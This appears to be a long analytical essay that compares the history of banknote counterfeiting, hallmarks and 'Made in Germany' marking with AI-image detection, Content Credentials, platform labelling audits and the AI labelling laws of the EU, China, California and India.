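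Prices give a rough check on these estimates. A shop that took 2.5 per cent off an unfamiliar dollar note can't have expected a third of such notes to be worthless, although a shopkeeper who planned to pass the note on might not have cared much. Early American Crime's *Counterfeiting in the Early United States*, a review of Mihm's book, considers the estimate that 10 to 50 per cent of notes were fake probably exaggerated. Fakes were common enough that merchants paid for detectors, but nobody knows what share of notes were fake, and "one in three" was a guess by a man with an interest in that figure.

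### Which reform did the work?

The federal government began issuing its own notes, the greenbacks, in 1862. From 1863 it chartered national banks, whose notes shared a design for each denomination and differed mainly in the bank's name. Federal bonds backed these notes, so a holder no longer had to wonder whether a distant bank could pay. In 1865 Congress imposed a 10 per cent tax on state banks' notes, effective the following year, which made it unprofitable to pay them out. The value of state notes in circulation fell from about $143 million in 1865 to about $4 million in 1867. The Secret Service began work in July 1865 as a Treasury division that hunted counterfeiters.

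Making banknotes harder to copy probably helped least. By the 1850s inventors had already tried special inks, watermarked paper and paper dyed with indigo, and forgers had found ways around them all. When the government introduced physically smaller notes in 1929, a counterfeit ten-dollar bill turned up within fifty days.

The tax removed thousands of designs, so a clerk had only a few to learn, and it ended the trade in notes from imaginary state banks. But it made no note harder to copy, and a uniform currency also helped forgers. A fake greenback could pass anywhere, whereas a fake Ohio note might have aroused suspicion in Boston. Forgers were soon copying the new money in quantity, so having fewer designs was not enough to stop them.

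Policing had been weak because no one was responsible for the whole currency. A bank had reason to pursue people who forged its own notes but little reason to pay for catching those who forged other banks' notes. The Treasury had used marshals and occasionally hired detectives such as Allan Pinkerton, but the Marshals Service notes that detectives were expensive and that spotting fake money was easier than catching the people behind it. The Secret Service made catching counterfeiters a permanent job and sent agents among them. The Library of Congress (2025) holds the diaries and letters of one agent, Kennoch, whom a newspaper thought better acquainted with counterfeiters than any other detective in the country.

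Mihm judges that the Secret Service had largely eradicated counterfeiting by the early twentieth century. A government survey in 1911 put the fake share of paper money at ten notes in a million. The government had an interest in a low figure, just as Wood had earlier had an interest in a high one, but even a share a hundred times larger would have been a vast improvement on the 1860s.

The timing suggests that policing accounted for much of the decline in counterfeiting. State notes had almost gone by 1867, but suppressing the counterfeiters took decades longer. The tax on state notes probably made the police work feasible, because it left agents with only a few designs to protect and one employer with an interest in protecting them all. The reforms came within about four years of one another, so nobody can separate their effects exactly.

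### Detectors and generators they have not seen

Developers usually build an AI-image detector by training a neural network on many pictures to tell real ones from generated ones. The network learns the traces left by the generators in its training data, so it can miss images from a new generator, just as a shopkeeper could miss a forgery not yet listed in the book.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection*, tested four recent detectors on pictures from two new generators, GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2. The detectors had scored between 91 and 98 per cent on older test collections, but they scored between 57 and 83 per cent on the new pictures, where guessing would give 50. The researchers then trained a detector on half of the new pictures, and it scored between 88 and 96 per cent on the rest, depending on the kind of picture. Detectors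 can therefore learn to spot new fakes, but only after somebody has collected examples of them.

The same decline appears in pictures that people posted on X. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) tested six systems on images that volunteers there had labelled as AI-generated, and on real photographs that they had flagged for misleading captions. One specialist detector caught 75 per cent of the AI images from early 2023 and 39 per cent of those from late 2025. The six systems mistook between 15 and 31 per cent of the real photographs for AI images.

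*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) was a harder test, released in October. It used 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online, many as evidence for some claim, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Ten specialist detectors caught 28 per cent of the fakes on average and wrongly flagged 12 per cent of the photographs. General-purpose AI models did better. The best, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, caught 60 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1.6 per cent of the photographs.

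General models had an advantage because they could draw on general knowledge. One classified a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire as fake partly because the sign had survived the wildfire. They also relied on captions and visible watermarks, and most caught fewer fakes when the researchers cropped these out. Nearly all the systems failed on small edits. In one case, somebody had removed two parked vehicles from a photograph to make it look as though a fire hazard had been cleared, and none of the 24 systems both accepted the original and rejected the edit.

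Commercial tools may do better than these results suggest. In *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, Ali (2026) found that a detector from the company Hive caught 168 of 200 GPT Image 2 pictures and flagged none of 200 real ones. It had evidently learned to recognise that generator, since it usually named it correctly. Three open detectors that predated the generator caught 7.5, 79 and 85 per cent of a larger sample, with false-alarm rates of 0.1, 5.5 and 16.8 per cent. However, Ali's real photographs were all at least twelve years old, and might be easier to recognise as real than recent ones.

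### What people can see for themselves

People's ability to spot AI-generated images unaided varies with the pictures. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) tested 165 people on examples chosen to be difficult, and they got 54 per cent right. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) drew on an online quiz with more than 12,500 players, who got 62 per cent right. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found that 1,664 adults correctly judged 85 per cent of a set of face portraits in which the AI versions were made in July 2025.

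*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 AI models on the same portraits. People in their twenties had averaged 88.5 per cent and people in their sixties 66, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 caught every AI portrait but also called 22.7 per cent of the real photographs fake. But when the researchers repeated the test with different labelled examples at the start, on average the models changed their answer at least once on about a quarter of the images.

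### Two per cent of a million

These scores come from tests in which about half or more of the images are fake. Suppose instead that a platform checks 1,000,000 images, of which 20,000 (2 per cent) are fake. A detector that catches 95 per cent of the fakes finds 19,000. If it also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 980,000 real images, it raises 49,000 false alarms. Only about 28 per cent of the 68,000 images it flags are fake.

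The table applies some of the measured rates to the same million images, on the generous assumption that they would hold on a real platform.

| Who or what is checking | Fakes caught | Real images flagged | Share of flagged images that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical detector (95% and 5%) | 19,000 | 49,000 | 28% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, in the test by Yu and colleagues | 12,000 | about 15,400 | 44% |
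| Two of Ali's three open detectors agreeing | about 13,900 | about 16,200 | 46% |
| Claude Fable 5, on the portraits of Kim and colleagues | 20,000 | about 223,000 | 8% |
| Adults of all ages, on the same portraits | about 16,900 | about 140,000 | 11% |

For 19 in every 20 flagged images to be fake, the hypothetical detector could raise only 1,000 false alarms among the 980,000 real images, a rate of about 0.1 per cent, or a fiftieth of the assumed rate. In Ali's test of three detectors, reducing false alarms also meant missing more fakes. Counting an image as fake if at least one detector flagged it caught 95.7 per cent of the fakes, but also 20.7 per cent of the real pictures. Requiring two to agree cut false alarms to 1.7 per cent and detection to 69.5 per cent. Requiring all three removed every false alarm in the sample but caught only 6.5 per cent of the fakes.

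Detectors are far more useful to someone who already has reason to be suspicious. If a fact-checker receives 1,000 doubtful images and half are fake, the hypothetical detector correctly flags 475 and wrongly flags 25, so a flag is right 95 per cent of the time. The arithmetic also explains why people stopped studying their money. If ten notes in a million are fake, a clerk who checks every note with a 5 per cent error rate wrongly questions about 50,000 honest customers while looking for those ten.

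### What a government can do with money

The American solution depended on Congress's power to tax state banknotes out of circulation, which has no good equivalent for pictures. Congress could do this because one sound dollar is as useful as another, so holders lost nothing when the variety disappeared. Photographs are not interchangeable, and a tax or ban on unsigned pictures would block important footage that a bystander recorded on an old phone. Few people would want the government to decide which images can circulate.

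Some economists argue that the monopoly was unnecessary even for money. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a reply to Gorton and two co-authors that blames the old system's costs partly on laws that stopped banks from opening branches. Larger banks would have meant fewer issuers and more familiar notes. Canada's banks had nationwide branches and kept issuing their own notes into the twentieth century. By analogy, a few well-known signers could make credentials easy to recognise without a law against unsigned pictures, although photographers who don't work for those signers would depend on them.

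An AI-generated picture also differs from a forged note in that it is often legitimate. An advertiser may use one openly, or a novelist may want one for a cover. The Secret Service could treat every imitation greenback as evidence of a crime, but police who found an unsigned or artificial picture would still have to show that someone had used it to deceive.

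## What a missing credential tells the viewer

A viewer might doubt an unsigned picture, even though police can't treat it as evidence of a crime. A Londoner who knew that every honest silversmith sent his work to be assayed would have been wary of an unmarked cup. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately worked out when buyers can draw this kind of conclusion from a missing statement.

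### Why good sellers disclose

Suppose five sellers have goods of quality 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and buyers pay a dollar for each unit of quality they expect. Each seller can prove the quality of their goods for free or keep quiet, but can't lie. If nobody proves anything, buyers expect the average and pay $60. The seller with 100 can get more by proving it. Buyers then know that the quiet sellers average only 50, so the seller with 80 also proves it. The average falls to 40, so the seller with 60 does the same, and then to 30, so the seller with 40 does too. Only the seller with 20 stays quiet, and buyers can work out the quality of those goods without proof.

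When sellers can prove quality, buyers learn the quality of what each one sells, even though no law requires disclosure. Economists call this unravelling. It doesn't happen in Akerlof's used-car market, where the best sellers leave because they can't prove their cars are good.

The result changes if proof costs money. At $15, the seller with 60 still comes forward, because $45 is better than the $40 that buyers would otherwise pay. The seller with 40 would keep only $25 after paying for proof but can get $30 by staying quiet with the seller with 20, so both stay quiet. If proof cost more than $40, even the best seller would stay quiet.

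Suppose that there are many sellers at each level and proof is free again, but half of the sellers have no way to provide it. Buyers can't tell a seller who has no proof from one who is hiding something. Sellers who could prove that their goods are worth $20 or $40 now withhold the proof, and buyers pay about $51 for anything without it. A seller with goods worth $20 gains $31 from the confusion, and a seller with goods worth $100 and no proof loses $49. Ronald Dye analysed a similar problem in 1985, in which investors can't tell whether a quiet manager has bad news or no news.

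Unravelling also depends on buyers drawing the right conclusion when a seller discloses nothing. Ginger Zhe Jin, who had also studied restaurant grades in Los Angeles, tested this with Michael Luca and Daniel Martin in a laboratory experiment published in 2021. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to show it to a second player, who then guessed the number. The second player earned more for an accurate guess, and the first earned more for a high one. In theory, the first player should show every number except 1.

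In practice, players showed high numbers and often hid low ones, because they expected the others to be too trusting. Many players did guess that hidden numbers were higher than they really were. They became sceptical enough only with repeated feedback about what the hidden numbers had been, and someone who believes a fake picture online may never get such feedback.

### How many genuine pictures need a credential

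For photographs, a Content Credential is the proof. How much a viewer can conclude from a missing one depends mainly on how many genuine pictures reach the viewer with one. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 pictures are fake and that none of the fakes has a trusted credential, although Horshack's pug shows that some would.

| Genuine pictures that arrive with a credential | Pictures without one, per 1,000 | Chance that such a picture is fake |
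|---|---|---|
| 10% | 902 | 2.2% |
| 50% | 510 | 3.9% |
| 90% | 118 | 17% |
| 99% | about 30 | 67% |

Even when half of all genuine pictures have a credential, a picture without one is only slightly more suspicious than average. The first column gives the share of genuine pictures that still have a credential when they reach the viewer. If 95 per cent of cameras signed their pictures but websites kept only 60 per cent of the records, that share would be 57 per cent.

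### Who attaches credentials

Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera to attach Content Credentials in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Sony and Canon also offer signing, mainly to professionals, while Nikon has suspended its service. Phones matter more because most people take pictures with them. Lynch and Hanna explain that the Pixel 10's camera app signs every JPEG automatically, which is the policy most likely to raise coverage, but Google sells only a small share of the world's phones. Samsung's Galaxy S25, released in early 2025, attaches credentials only to pictures made or edited with its AI tools.

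Apple's optional Reference Image mode works only with the main camera of its two new models. At launch, the mode was unavailable in China, and iPhone 18 Pro owners in the European Union could view reference images but not take them, according to Pogorelec's *Apple is building photo verification for the people who need it most* (2026).

AI companies have gone further than camera makers, though not consistently. OpenAI and Google's Gemini write C2PA records into the pictures they generate. Meta AI instead uses an older IPTC metadata field, which LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube failed to recognise in a March 2026 test. In 2025, OpenAI attached a credential to videos from its Sora app, but not to those that developers made through its API. The Decoder, a technology news site, found that right-clicking on a Sora video and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without the credential.

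A viewer also needs software that shows the record. Google Photos does, but Google lists support only for versions 2.1 and 2.2 of the standard, and the app can't read records stored online instead of in the file. C2PA's remedy for stripped records depends on online storage. According to DAIDAC's *Can We Trust AI Labels?*, LinkedIn puts a "CR" badge on pictures with credentials, and clicking it shows the camera or software, the date and the issuer. But anyone can paste a copy of that badge onto a picture, as *Media Integrity and Authentication* points out, so a badge inside the picture proves nothing.

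### What platforms remove

In October 2025, Washington Post reporters generated a video with Sora, confirmed that it had a credential, and posted it to eight social platforms with the default settings. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reported that all eight removed the credential. Only YouTube told viewers that the clip was "altered or synthetic", and only in a description they had to open. One clip can't show how often platforms preserve credentials or label AI videos, but a viewer who looked for this clip's credential would have found none.

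Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran a larger test of labelling that month. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169, about a third. Pinterest had the highest rate, 55 per cent. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool, and Google and Meta regularly missed content from their own generators. The companies did not dispute the findings.

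Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 per cent, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. Whether an item got a label depended on the tool that made it, the device used to upload it and the platform.

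These results show how little a viewer can learn from a missing AI label. Suppose a fifth of the pictures on a platform come from AI. If the platform labels 67 per cent of them, about 8 per cent of the unlabelled pictures are AI-generated, so the viewer has learned something. At Instagram's labelling rate, the figure is about 18 per cent, close to the 20 per cent the viewer started with. Both audits also used tools whose makers had promised to mark their output, so people who choose tools that don't mark their output would escape labelling more often.

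The table above depends on whether platforms preserve the credentials of genuine photographs, which neither publication tested. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that most upload paths strip them, as do screenshots and re-encoding. In a sign of progress, TikTok took a seat on the coalition's steering committee in July, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). But Google, Meta and Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, already had seats when the Post ran its test. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that the platforms have the talent to support the standard immediately and lack only the will.

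Labels that do appear may get little attention. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* reports that over 29 days in October 2024, users saw the "AI info" label on more than 360 million pieces of content on Facebook alone. Across all Meta's apps, users interacted with the label on nearly 6 million pieces, at most about one in 60 of those they saw labeled.

### How viewers read marks and gaps

If platforms mark only artificial items, viewers may assume that everything else is genuine. Gordon Pennycook, Adam Bear, Evan Collins and David Rand demonstrated this with news headlines in 2020. They showed Americans a mix of true and false headlines, and some participants saw warnings on some of the false ones. The warnings slightly reduced belief in the headlines that carried them. But the participants who saw warnings also found the unmarked false headlines more believable than a control group did, apparently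 because they assumed somebody had checked them.

In a second experiment, people who saw no warnings were willing to share 29.8 per cent of the false headlines. People who saw warnings on some of them were willing to share 16.1 per cent of those with warnings, but 36.2 per cent of those without. Pennycook and colleagues called this the implied truth effect. It disappeared when they also marked some accurate headlines as true, since readers could then see that nobody had checked the unmarked headlines. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews this research and notes that merely explaining the labelling policy does not remove the effect.

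AI labels on pictures cause similar problems. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) surveyed more than 1,300 people in the United States and the European Union. A label on an AI image made a false claim beside it less believable, as intended, but it also made a true claim beside it less believable. Where labels were in use, people also found false claims more believable if an ordinary photograph accompanied them. Someone who puts a false caption on a real photograph therefore benefits from the labels on other people's pictures.

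People may also take a label to mean more than it does. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites work by Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi, who linked readers' distrust of headlines labelled as AI-generated to their assumption that AI had done all the work.

Lynch and Hanna write that Google sorts pictures by whether they carry proof of how they were made, rather than into "AI" and "not AI", because of the implied truth effect. The headline experiment supports this choice, because marking true headlines removed the false reassurance. But almost every genuine photograph would currently fall into the group without proof.

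In 2023 Kevin Feng and colleagues, some of whom worked at Adobe, showed 595 people in the United States and Britain a simulated social media feed, first without provenance information and then with it. The information often made people doubt deceptive pictures, especially when it revealed that they combined several images. But some people also stopped believing honest pictures when the provenance record was incomplete or invalid, which can happen when someone crops a picture in a program that doesn't support credentials.

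People's suspicion also depends on what else they think is in circulation. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues with Airbnb hosts' profiles, all written by people. Telling readers that AI had written a profile reduced their trust only if they believed they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles. Most social media users now know they are looking at such a mixture.

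### The liar's dividend

The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the phrase "liar's dividend" for the advantage fakes give people who want to deny something real. In August 2024, Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to invent a crowd at Detroit's airport. Thousands of people had been there, and news organisations had their own pictures and video of the crowd.

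In five survey experiments published in 2024, Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians gain support by falsely dismissing real scandals as misinformation. More than 15,000 American adults learned of a real scandal involving a politician and then saw a response that the researchers had written for the politician. When participants read about the scandal, the false denial raised the politician's support, even among supporters of the other party, and worked better than apologising or saying nothing. It largely failed when they saw video of the scandal.

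The experiments took place before anyone could cheaply generate convincing video, so video evidence may now be less effective against false denials. Ferrara argues that the reward for strategic denial grows as synthetic media spreads, but he does not measure this. In the experiments, the denials did not reduce people's general trust in the media, so one politician's lie may do less widespread damage than critics fear.

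A valid credential, unlike a missing one, can be useful even if very few other pictures have one. A journalist with a signed video can answer a politician's denial today. Gregory recalls that he and his colleagues at WITNESS, a human rights organisation, began building tools for this purpose about fifteen years ago, after people repeatedly dismissed real footage from places such as Syria as false. But once the public expects credentials, a liar can ask why a genuine video doesn't have one. WITNESS raised this problem as early as 2019, when it asked in *Ticks or It Didn't Happen* what happens if the ticks "work too well".

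### The example of encrypted websites

Web browsers had, and later solved, a similar problem with missing marks. In the 2000s most pages travelled unencrypted, so anyone on the same network could read or alter them. Browsers showed a padlock for encrypted pages and nothing for the rest. In 2009 the security researcher Moxie Marlinspike demonstrated sslstrip, a program that exploited this. It sat between a customer and a bank, kept an encrypted connection with the bank, and passed the customer an unencrypted page. The browser gave no warning because unencrypted pages were normal, and few customers noticed that the padlock was missing.

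Encryption then became much easier to get. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate issuer, opened to the public in December 2015 with free certificates and software that installed and renewed them automatically. From January 2017 Google's Chrome browser displayed "Not secure" on unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers, and from July 2018 on all unencrypted pages. According to Let's Encrypt, the share of page loads that were encrypted rose from 58 per cent in June 2017 to 81 per cent in February 2020. The free certificates and the warnings probably both contributed, as did Google's search engine, which had slightly favoured encrypted sites since 2014. In 2025 Google announced that from October 2026 Chrome would by default ask users' permission before opening an unencrypted public site for the first time.

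Browser makers first made it free for websites to encrypt their traffic, then warned people where mistakes could do the most harm, and warned them everywhere only when most traffic was already encrypted. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, argues that media could follow the same path. He compares an unsigned video to an unencrypted bank website, which would make most people suspicious. flyingpenguin's *Cryptographic Provenance of C2PA Ain’t Gonna Stop Deepfakes*, a blog post that quotes him, objects that browsers enforce encryption automatically, so platforms would have to refuse to show unsigned content to get the same result. That would give institutions a signal of trust and put everyone else under suspicion.

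Another problem with the comparison is that people misread website certificates. A certificate confirms that the server controls the address in the browser, not that the owner is honest, and a fraudster who registers an address resembling a bank's can get one free within minutes. By the end of the 2010s most phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, had a padlock. Google removed the padlock from Chrome in 2023, after its research found that only 11 per cent of participants understood what it meant. Golaszewski and colleagues make a similar complaint about Content Credentials. C2PA did not design them to establish authenticity, but some of its supporters have talked as if it had.

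Despite this objection, the comparison partly holds. Encryption achieved its narrower purpose of stopping people on the network from reading or altering pages, and nearly universal credentials could likewise stop silent changes to pictures. But the transition would be harder. A website's owner can fix a missing certificate in an afternoon, but a picture may have passed through several people before it reaches the viewer, and nobody can go back and have the camera sign it.

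Browsers also adopted a more limited remedy for sslstrip that might suit media better. Since about 2010 a website has been able to declare that it will always use encryption, and Chrome comes with a built-in list of sites that have done so. The browser then refuses unencrypted copies of those sites. A news agency could likewise promise that every picture it has published since a certain date has a credential. A picture that supposedly came from the agency after that date but had no credential would then be suspicious, even if hardly anyone else signed anything. Platforms would have to stop stripping the agency's credentials, and viewers' software would need a record of the promise. The method can't help with photographs from people who have made no such promise.

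### People without credentials

In the example with free proof, half of the sellers could not prove their quality, and buyers paid $51 for goods without proof. If only a tenth could not, the price would fall to about $34, because most sellers who offered no proof would have something to hide. A seller who could not prove that their goods were worth $100 would then get less for the same goods. Similarly, honest people without credentials would lose credibility as more people acquired credentials.

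Susser and colleagues argue that deterring people from stripping records would require treating a missing record as suspicious, so all content, artificial or not, would need a record. Arosha Bandara, who studies AI labels at Britain's Open University, told the Washington Post that the result could be a dystopia in which people mistrust every photograph until somebody authenticates it.

Owners of old or cheap phones would be the largest group to lose. Others would lose because using credentials is dangerous for them. Masnick (2026), on the technology site Techdirt, retells a scenario from a WITNESS report about a documentary filmmaker who wants to pass on footage of corporate wrongdoing anonymously. Her distributors require software that supports C2PA, and she gave her name, email address and country when she installed it. If the software writes those details into the footage, she has to choose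 between sending evidence that identifies her and sending evidence without a credential, which people might presume to be false.

Almost no photograph taken before October 2023 has a credential from its camera, but archives can still time-stamp their scans. Doing so soon is worthwhile, because a picture time-stamped this year can't have come from a generator released next year.

A video from Cameroon shows the harm that presuming unsigned material false could do. In July 2018 footage spread online of men in uniform shooting two women and two small children, and the government dismissed it as fake news. Journalists at BBC Africa Eye matched the line of mountains in the background to a place near the village of Zelevet in the far north. They compared the buildings with satellite images to narrow the date to the spring of 2015, and used the shadows to confirm it. The government arrested seven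 soldiers, and a military court later convicted several of them. The investigation took skilled people weeks of work, but it did not need a credential. If the public had presumed unsigned video to be false, the government could have kept to its denial.

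## Compulsory labels, from "Made in Germany" to the EU AI Act

Rather than treat unsigned pictures as suspect, several governments now require the people and companies that produce artificial material to mark it.

This changes who wants the mark. A silversmith wanted the leopard's head on a cup because buyers paid more for it, so cheats forged it and honest smiths were glad to see them caught. An advertiser gains nothing from labelling a picture of an AI-generated model "AI-generated". A cheat leaves the label off, and no trademark owner will sue because nobody owns the words.

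Missing marks are also harder to find than forged ones. An inspector looking for false kosher symbols can ask the certifier about each package that carries one. Finding missing AI labels means searching all unlabeled content for AI-generated items, which requires a detector and produces false alarms.

Regulators can avoid this by testing the generator. An official can generate a hundred pictures with a company's software and count how many carry the mark, much as the Royal Mint tested scrapings from the assay offices. This works for companies that serve the public, but not for people who run generators at home.

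### The Merchandise Marks Act of 1887

For years Sheffield's cutlers had complained that German firms were passing off cheap knives as Sheffield-made. In 1886 a royal commission listed such fraud among the lesser causes of a slump in British trade. Parliament passed the Merchandise Marks Act, which the Sheffield Cutlers' Company had helped to draft, in 1887. Harvey's *‘Hidden’ British Protectionism* (2021), a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, finds that supporters disagreed about the Act's purpose. Some wanted only to stop fraud, while others hoped it would protect British manufacturers from foreign competition at a time when Britain was committed to free trade.

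The Act made it a crime to sell goods under a false description, including a false place of manufacture, with a penalty of up to two years' hard labour, and it let customs officers seize suspect goods. The officers took this to mean that goods from a non-English-speaking country with English words on them must also name the place where they were made. They would stop cloth marked "Superfine black silk, 36 yards" if it named no country. American goods with the same words could pass, as could goods with no words. The duty was therefore narrower than in the popular version of the story, in which Britain forced every foreign maker to mark every product.

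That last exception let a merchant import blank German knives and add a misleading mark after they had cleared customs, and several manufacturers told a parliamentary committee in 1890 that merchants were doing this sort of thing. Howard Vincent, a Conservative MP who campaigned against free trade, wanted the words "made abroad" on every foreign product, but the committee voted him down. The government could not order marking for particular kinds of import until a new Act allowed it in 1926.

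Honest traders meanwhile had trouble at the ports. Customs detained 22,286 parcels in the year 1888–89, and the deputy chairman of the customs board admitted that most of the goods stopped in 1888 and 1889 were not fraudulent. Officers had stopped them because their descriptions were in English.

The checks also covered goods that were only changing ships in Britain. Officers at Folkestone stopped a consignment of Belgian gloves labelled "Neptune". It was due to sail on 29 August but did not leave until 19 September, and the shipper lost all of that customer's business. Charles Wilson, an MP who owned steamships, said that merchants now sent falsely marked goods directly to other countries, so the Act did not help British manufacturers and British ships lost the freight.

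Harvey compared British imports from Germany and Belgium with imports from other countries in the decades before and after the Act, allowing for prices and other influences. He found no evidence that the Act halted the growth of German imports. He then used India's import records to test the shippers' complaint, and found strong evidence that the Act damaged Britain's re-export trade and encouraged rival countries to trade directly with British colonies. Germany had also begun to subsidise steamship lines to Asia and Australia in 1886, so Britain might have lost some of that trade anyway.

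### Did the label become a badge of quality?

Franz Reuleaux, a German engineer, reported from the Philadelphia world's fair of 1876 that his country's products had a reputation for being cheap and nasty. Twenty years later, Ernest Edwin Williams's polemic *Made in Germany* warned British readers that they would find those words all over the house, from the piano to the kitchen mug. People often say the Act backfired and turned a mark of shame into a sign of quality.

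Some evidence from the time supports this. John Kay, who represented a large Glasgow textile importer, told the 1890 committee that German manufacturers liked the Act very much and put their names on goods whenever they could. Merchants who had sold foreign goods under their own names complained that a mark of origin gave away a trade secret, because customers who liked the goods could now find out where they came from. The historian Ross Hoffman concluded in 1933 that the Act had made British and colonial buyers aware of the quality of German manufactures.

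But the merchants who said the Act was advertising their rivals also wanted Parliament to relax it. One of them, Kenric Murray of the London Chamber of Commerce, told the same committee that buyers did not care at all where goods came from. That can't be true if the label was winning customers for Germany. Harvey's result doesn't settle the question, because German imports would have kept growing whether the label helped or made no difference. German industry also had other advantages. The economic historian John Brown attributes the success of its cotton firms in Britain largely to better marketing.

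At most, the label helped buyers connect goods they already liked with the country that made them. This was useful to German makers because their goods were improving, and it would have hurt them if the goods had stayed bad. Some economists argue that "Made in Germany" can itself signal quality, because setting up a factory in an advanced industrial country is expensive and makers of shoddy goods would not bother. An "AI-generated" label can't signal quality this way, because careless and careful users pay the same to run the same generator.

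### The European rules

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems and offer them under their own names, to put a hidden mark on synthetic text, pictures, sound and video so that software can detect it. Deployers, who use such systems in their work, must disclose deepfakes with a visible label at the latest when somebody first sees or hears them. They cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark to do this.

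Systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to add the hidden mark. This extension came from amendments that took effect only on 27 July, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Companies that break the rules risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a firm with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €60 million.

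The Act defines a deepfake as an AI-generated or AI-altered picture, sound or video that resembles real people, things or events and would falsely seem authentic. This definition is broad under the European Commission's guidelines. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) reports that even a photorealistic portrait of an invented person can count, since such a person could exist. An advertisement needs a label if it uses AI to make a product look better than it is, but not if it only puts the real product against an AI-generated background. Film-makers must disclose digital replicas of actors, though in obviously creative works they can do so discreetly.

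AI-written text needs a visible label only if it informs the public on a matter of public interest and nobody has reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility for it. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a spelling check does not count as review. A newspaper can therefore print an AI-written report without a label if an editor has checked its substance and the newspaper takes editorial responsibility for it.

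### The Code of Practice

The Act does not specify a technique. The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 June 2026, fills in the details. It concludes that no single technique is yet good enough, so companies that sign it must attach digitally signed metadata to pictures, sound, video and documents, and add an invisible watermark. OpenAI already used both, and Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, reported in August that OpenAI had extended them to sound.

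Plain text can't carry metadata, so the code requires only a watermark, and it exempts passages under 200 tokens (about 150 words). Anthropic announced in August that future Claude models would watermark their text. Some critics objected that steering a model's choice of words must make its writing worse. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reports Bontcheva's reply that quality suffers only in very short texts, which is why the code exempts them. Detection is also weaker in short texts. With the numbers used earlier, an unedited watermarked passage of 150 words would have a z-score of about 3.7, which a human-written passage would reach about once in 8,000 tests.

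Signatories must also offer a way to check for their marks, free of charge in most cases. They may limit the text checker to verified users such as journalists, researchers and the police, because a wrong result could mislead the public. By 2 February 2027 they must have a solution that makes watermark checks work across companies. Until then, someone checking a suspicious picture may have to try one company's tool after another.

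Under the code, visible labels should show the capital letters "AI" where people will notice them without clicking. The EU supplies a free icon, which firms may use or replace with their own. In a video, the label must reappear after interruptions such as advertising breaks, and an audio deepfake must begin with a short spoken notice.

By 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission (2026), 266 organisations had signed. The section for providers had 103 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The list did not include xAI, which makes Grok, or the makers of the image generator Midjourney and the voice generator ElevenLabs. They may comply in other ways, but Faegre Drinker expects authorities to look more closely at companies that have not signed (*EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate*, 2026).

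### Who falls outside the European rules

Somebody who makes a deepfake at home and posts it on social media does not have to label it under Article 50, because the AI Act does not cover personal, non-professional use. An advertising agency that posts the same video must label it. A social network that only hosts the video does not have to, although the guidelines encourage platforms to help.

Open-source systems must follow the marking rules, but the guidelines exclude components, such as a model that is not a complete system. A person who downloads a bare model, runs it on a home computer and posts the results for fun therefore seems to break no marking rule. The code also requires signatories to forbid people from deliberately removing marks, but states that nobody can guarantee they will obey. For open-source software, a note in the documentation satisfies this requirement.

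### China, California and India

China, California and India have drawn the lines differently. The table compares them with the EU.

| | Who must mark | Who must show viewers | Who checks | Who escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, from August 2026 | Providers, for text, pictures, sound and video | Professional users, for deepfakes and some text | National authorities, and the EU's AI Office for some systems | Private individuals; platforms that only host |
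| China, from September 2025 | Generating services | Generating services, platforms, and users who post | Platforms, under the internet regulator and other agencies | Systems not offered to the public in China |
| California, from August 2026 | Providers with over a million monthly users, for pictures, sound and video | Large platforms, from January 2027 | The attorney general, and city and county lawyers | Text; smaller providers |
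| India, from February 2026 | Services that let people create realistic synthetic media | The same services, and large social networks | Social networks, under the government | Text; routine editing |

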